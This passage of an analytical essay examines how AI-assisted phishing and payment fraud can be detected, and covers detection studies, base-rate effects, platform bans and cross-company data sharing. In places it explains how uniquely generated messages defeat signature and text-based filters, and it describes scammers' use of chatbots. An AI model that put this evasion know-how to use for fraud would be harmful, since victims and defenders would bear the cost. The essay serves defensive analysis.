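In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, asking how likely each was to be suspicious. It caught 353 of the phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the legitimate ones.

Claude did worst on everyday phishing emails, which should have been the easiest to detect. It caught only 81% of the 53 taken from online databases, but all nine written by human experts. The 53 seem to account for all ten of its misses. Claude often flagged the sender's address as suspicious, a clue that would be missing if a fraudster wrote from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

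Eighteen honest emails are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. Even a detector with a true rate of 15% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms among 18. At that rate, the host in the example would get 1.5 million false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 honest emails with no false alarms.

Later tests, on websites rather than emails, used far more legitimate examples and found many false alarms. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a GPT model caught 94% of phishing sites, wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate ones and was unsure about another 22%. A Gemini model caught 90% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If one site in 10,000 were fraudulent, only about 0.3% of the sites the GPT model flagged would be fraudulent, even without counting those it was unsure about.

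In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) tested phishing detectors at several base rates. They collected 617,000 web pages over 17 months, taking most of the legitimate ones from the browsing records of more than six million users of a security product. They then set each detector to catch 90% of the phishing sites and counted how many of its alarms were correct. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received only instructions, with a smaller language model they had trained on the data.

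| Share of sites that are phishing | Right alarms, trained model | Right alarms, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 4% |

Every row uses the same detectors, and only the proportion of honest sites changes. Several earlier studies used test sets in which half the sites were phishing. Dalton and colleagues conclude that unrealistic base rates explain most of the field's strong results. Their own test is somewhat harder than real traffic because they removed some of the easiest phishing sites. Newer models may well do better too. But even a base rate of 0.05% is five times the one in the email example.

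Fraud is easier to detect when it makes up a larger share of payments, as it does in some datasets. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a system for screening payments by AI agents on about 259,000 artificial transactions, of which roughly 0.6% were fraudulent. The system held back or rejected 65% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, so about 27% of the payments it stopped were fraudulent.

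The detection system missed mostly small frauds. It let through 35% of the fraudulent payments but only 17% of the money, so the frauds it missed averaged about $270 and the ones it caught about $690. Missing the smaller frauds makes sense for a bank that wants to limit its losses, but it also helps fraudsters who take small sums. The data were simulated, so the exact figures mean little for real payments.

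### When no two messages are alike

An email host can stop a mass mailing after a few people report it. One way is to break the reported email into short, overlapping runs of words and look for the same runs in other emails. Two copies of a template that differ only in the company's name share almost all of these runs. If a scammer sends a million copies and one recipient in 1,000 reports the email, the host learns about it after roughly 1,000 deliveries and can block most of the other 999,000 copies or remove them from inboxes.

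If an agent writes every email separately, a reported email shares few phrases with the rest, so one report stops only one email. Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models make signature detection, which looks for known malicious content, obsolete. That conclusion is too strong, because filters can also match links, sending domains and reply addresses.

Detectors that judge the text itself also have more trouble with AI writing. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry. Nine did worse on AI-written material than on human-written material. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the detector that did best on human-written phishing scored 0.78 on it but 0.53 on AI-written phishing. Its score also depended heavily on which model wrote the phishing. On messages generated by the same procedure,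 it scored 0.19 for Claude's and 0.64 for Llama's.

Chen and colleagues found a possible reason when they measured how strongly messages combined persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority and friendliness. In human writing, every combination they reported was stronger in phishing than in honest messages, but in AI writing this was true of only two of the 21 combinations, and the differences were tiny. When a model writes a polite, persuasive payment reminder for an honest firm, the result looks much like a fraudster's.

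The drop in accuracy may overstate the problem. The human and AI messages came from different collections, and the researchers used the published detectors without retraining them on AI-written phishing. Retraining on newer data may recover some of the lost accuracy.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) repeats earlier findings that filters using keywords, sender reputation or metadata (information about a message, such as its sender) do much worse on rephrased emails. Rewording an email doesn't change its sender's reputation, so the keywords presumably account for most of the decline. In the paper's own test, which used 3,300 real emails and 19,800 rewritten ones, two language models were good at recognising phishing, but their results depended on whether they were given the metadata.

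Fraudsters also leave traces outside the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, "Date Bait", that sent Indonesian men to Telegram through a tracking link with a promotional code. A fake service for recovering stolen money, "False Witness", sometimes used the same invented lawyers at several invented law firms. A link, code or lawyer's name that appears in hundreds of messages reveals the operation, even if the wording of the messages varies.

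A domain's age also helps detect fraud. The fraudster behind the August 2026 invoices registered the lookalike domain three days before sending a million emails. Few honest companies write to thousands of accounts departments about overdue bills within days of registering a domain.

A fraudster can vary all of this too, but it costs more than varying the words. A $1 domain abandoned after ten emails adds 10 cents to each attempt. Bank accounts are the hardest to vary. If a million emails lead to 10,000 conversations and the fraudster has 50 mule accounts, each account number appears in about 200 conversations. A host that looked for account numbers could connect those conversations even if they had no sentence in common, but only at a late stage, since most fraudsters don't mention the account in the first email.

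### Three partial views

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Email host | Similar messages, the sender's history, replies | Whether the debt is real, whether anyone paid |
| Bank | The account's age and holder, payments from strangers, how fast the money leaves | The emails that led to the payment |
| Agent platform | Instructions, drafts, many conversations under one customer | Whether the customer sent the drafts, where the money went |

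The email host has the most messages to compare, but a fraudster can spread a campaign over several hosts. The bank gets the clearest evidence, but only after the first victims have paid. For example, five unrelated firms might pay a two-week-old account that forwards the money within an hour.

Some of the evidence of fraud that reaches an agent platform is unmistakable, and clearer than anything an email filter receives. The people behind Date Bait asked ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

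Fraud is much harder to recognise in a single conversation than in everything one customer does. The safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tried failed to flag romance-scam chats, but a platform could more easily notice that one customer's agent is courting 300 people at once under 300 names. However, an honest debt collector also has thousands of similar conversations about money, and a fraudster can divide the work among several accounts. OpenAI says some of the people it investigates also use different companies' models for different steps.

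Platforms are the only companies that can check prompts for fraud. Chen and colleagues found that three of the 18 defences they reviewed did this, while 15 examined the finished message. Checking prompts does not stop a fraudster who runs an open-weight model privately.

Several weak clues can combine into strong evidence of fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudulent invoice is 50 times as likely as an honest one to come from a new domain, 20 times as likely to name a new bank account, and 100 times as likely to come from someone an agent platform has flagged. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, the new domain alone raises the chance of fraud to about 0.5%, the new account to 0.2% and the flag to 1%. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds, so all three raise the chance to 91%. At present, the email host, the bank and the platform may each hold only one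 of these clues and have no good reason to act on it.

### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Later editions report 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 (January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026), nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

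The eightfold rise does not show that scams increased eightfold, because these figures cover every kind of violation. The 2026 editions also mention rules that the 2025 edition did not, including limits on where people may use the service, so the first two figures may not be comparable. Anthropic may also have gained users or improved its detection. Each account is counted separately, so one person registering millions of accounts could also have contributed to the rise.

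The figures also don't show how many honest customers lost their accounts. Users filed 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, or about one for every 20 bans. Appeals are an imperfect count of wrongful bans, because some fraudsters will have appealed and some honest customers will have left without appealing.

The companies' threat reports give more detail about what scammers do. Anthropic (2025) describes a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that sell invented identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes scams and fraud among seven areas of harm. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that, within a three-month period, the company acted against networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

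OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial tasks. Its operators used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in six languages, including less common ones such as Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They were trying to reach people a Cambodian gang could hardly have written to before, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that any of those people paid.

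Estimates of the damage are weak because they come mainly from what the scammers typed. OpenAI thinks Date Bait probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, and the operators' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Scammers who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, and the operators may also have done much of their business where OpenAI couldn't see it.

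OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That comparison leaves out any scam that OpenAI failed to recognise. It is also a poor measure of the balance of harm, because a scammer may send one draft to thousands of people, while checking a suspicious text protects one person.

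Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* reported in April 2025 that the company was blocking about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts every hour. The same month, Google's *2024 Ads Safety Report* said the company had suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over scam ads that impersonated public figures, and that reports of such ads had fallen by 90%. The fall in reports is more useful than either count because it gives some idea of what the suspensions achieved. But none of these figures measures fraud by people who use AI agents.

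All these reports leave out the fraudsters nobody caught. A platform that closes 10,000 scam accounts could have missed another 1,000 or another million.

### When is a minute of someone's time worth it?

A person could check the emails the filter flags. At the average American wage, a one-minute check would cost 58 cents. Reading all 10 million emails in the example would therefore cost $5.8 million, while reading only the 11,000 flagged ones would cost about $6,300, or $6.50 for each fraudulent email among them.

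Spending $6.50 is worthwhile only if the email would have taken more than that. In Heiding and colleagues' profit model, the average phishing email takes $1.72 at the median rate of turning clicks into money, and $5.78 at the highest rate. Reviewing the alarms would therefore cost more than it saved, even with the model's generous inputs.

A second automatic check cuts the number of alarms to 956 and the cost of review to about 58 cents for each fraudulent email found. That is worth paying if finding one is worth $1.72, but not if it is worth only 44 cents, as the lowest rate implies.

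In general, reviewing an alarm pays if

precision × expected loss per fraudulent email > cost of the review

Human review is therefore least suited to low-yield fraud, as it was to the tiny agent payments in Srivastava and Paul's test. It is easier to justify for large invoices. If an email asks for $50,000, spending $6.50 to review it is worthwhile as long as more than one such email in about 7,700 would otherwise have succeeded. A minute may not be enough, however, because the reviewer often can't tell whether an invoice is real without phoning the supplier.

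People are more useful for investigating whole campaigns. Suppose a program links 10,000 emails through a shared reply address, and each email would steal an average of 5 cents. Spending even a minute on one email wouldn't be worthwhile, but an hour spent on the group costs $35 and could prevent $500 of losses. The investigator's findings can also be used to improve the filter. This works only if the program can find the link, which gives fraudsters another reason to avoid reusing addresses and accounts.

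### Sharing warnings without sharing everyone's mail

Companies already share tips about fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, and later gave further information to other companies and the authorities. It closed the network's accounts, but might have taken longer to notice them without the tip.

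Regular sharing would do more, because a warning is most valuable in the first hours of a campaign. Sharing would also help companies estimate how much fraud none of them detects. Suppose a bank identifies 200 fraudsters, an agent platform identifies 100, and ten are on both lists. The platform has found 5% of the bank's fraudsters. If it has also found 5% of all fraudsters, there are about 2,000 in total. This estimate is too low if both companies tend to catch the same careless fraudsters, but it would be better than a count of closed accounts.

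The danger is that companies would share far more than they need to. An email host that sent every suspicious message to a common database would mostly send honest people's mail, since 91% of the alarms in the example are false. Those messages would include invoices, medical bills and family quarrels about money. Conversations with AI models can be even more private.

Most of the benefit of sharing fraud data comes from small pieces of information, such as an account number, a domain or a reply address, with the date and the reason for suspicion. Hashing these details before sharing them gives limited protection. A hash turns a phone number into a code that nobody can reverse directly, but there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the match. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, protects the data better because it lets two companies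 find the entries that appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from liability for sharing information with each other about suspected money laundering, if they follow its rules. Email hosts and AI companies don't get the same protection, even though they may notice the fraud first.

Shared lists also spread mistakes. If 1% of a list of 100,000 bank accounts is wrong, 1,000 innocent people are on it. A customer wrongly flagged by one bank can go to another, but if every bank uses the list, the customer may be unable to get paid anywhere and may never learn why.

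It therefore seems reasonable to let a shared warning trigger a delay or a closer look, but a company should need some evidence of its own before it closes an account. That evidence also provides the independent second check. Entries should expire unless somebody confirms them, and people should be able to find out that they are listed and object. Fraudsters can object too, but a mule account that stays frozen for a week during an appeal is of little use for collecting money.
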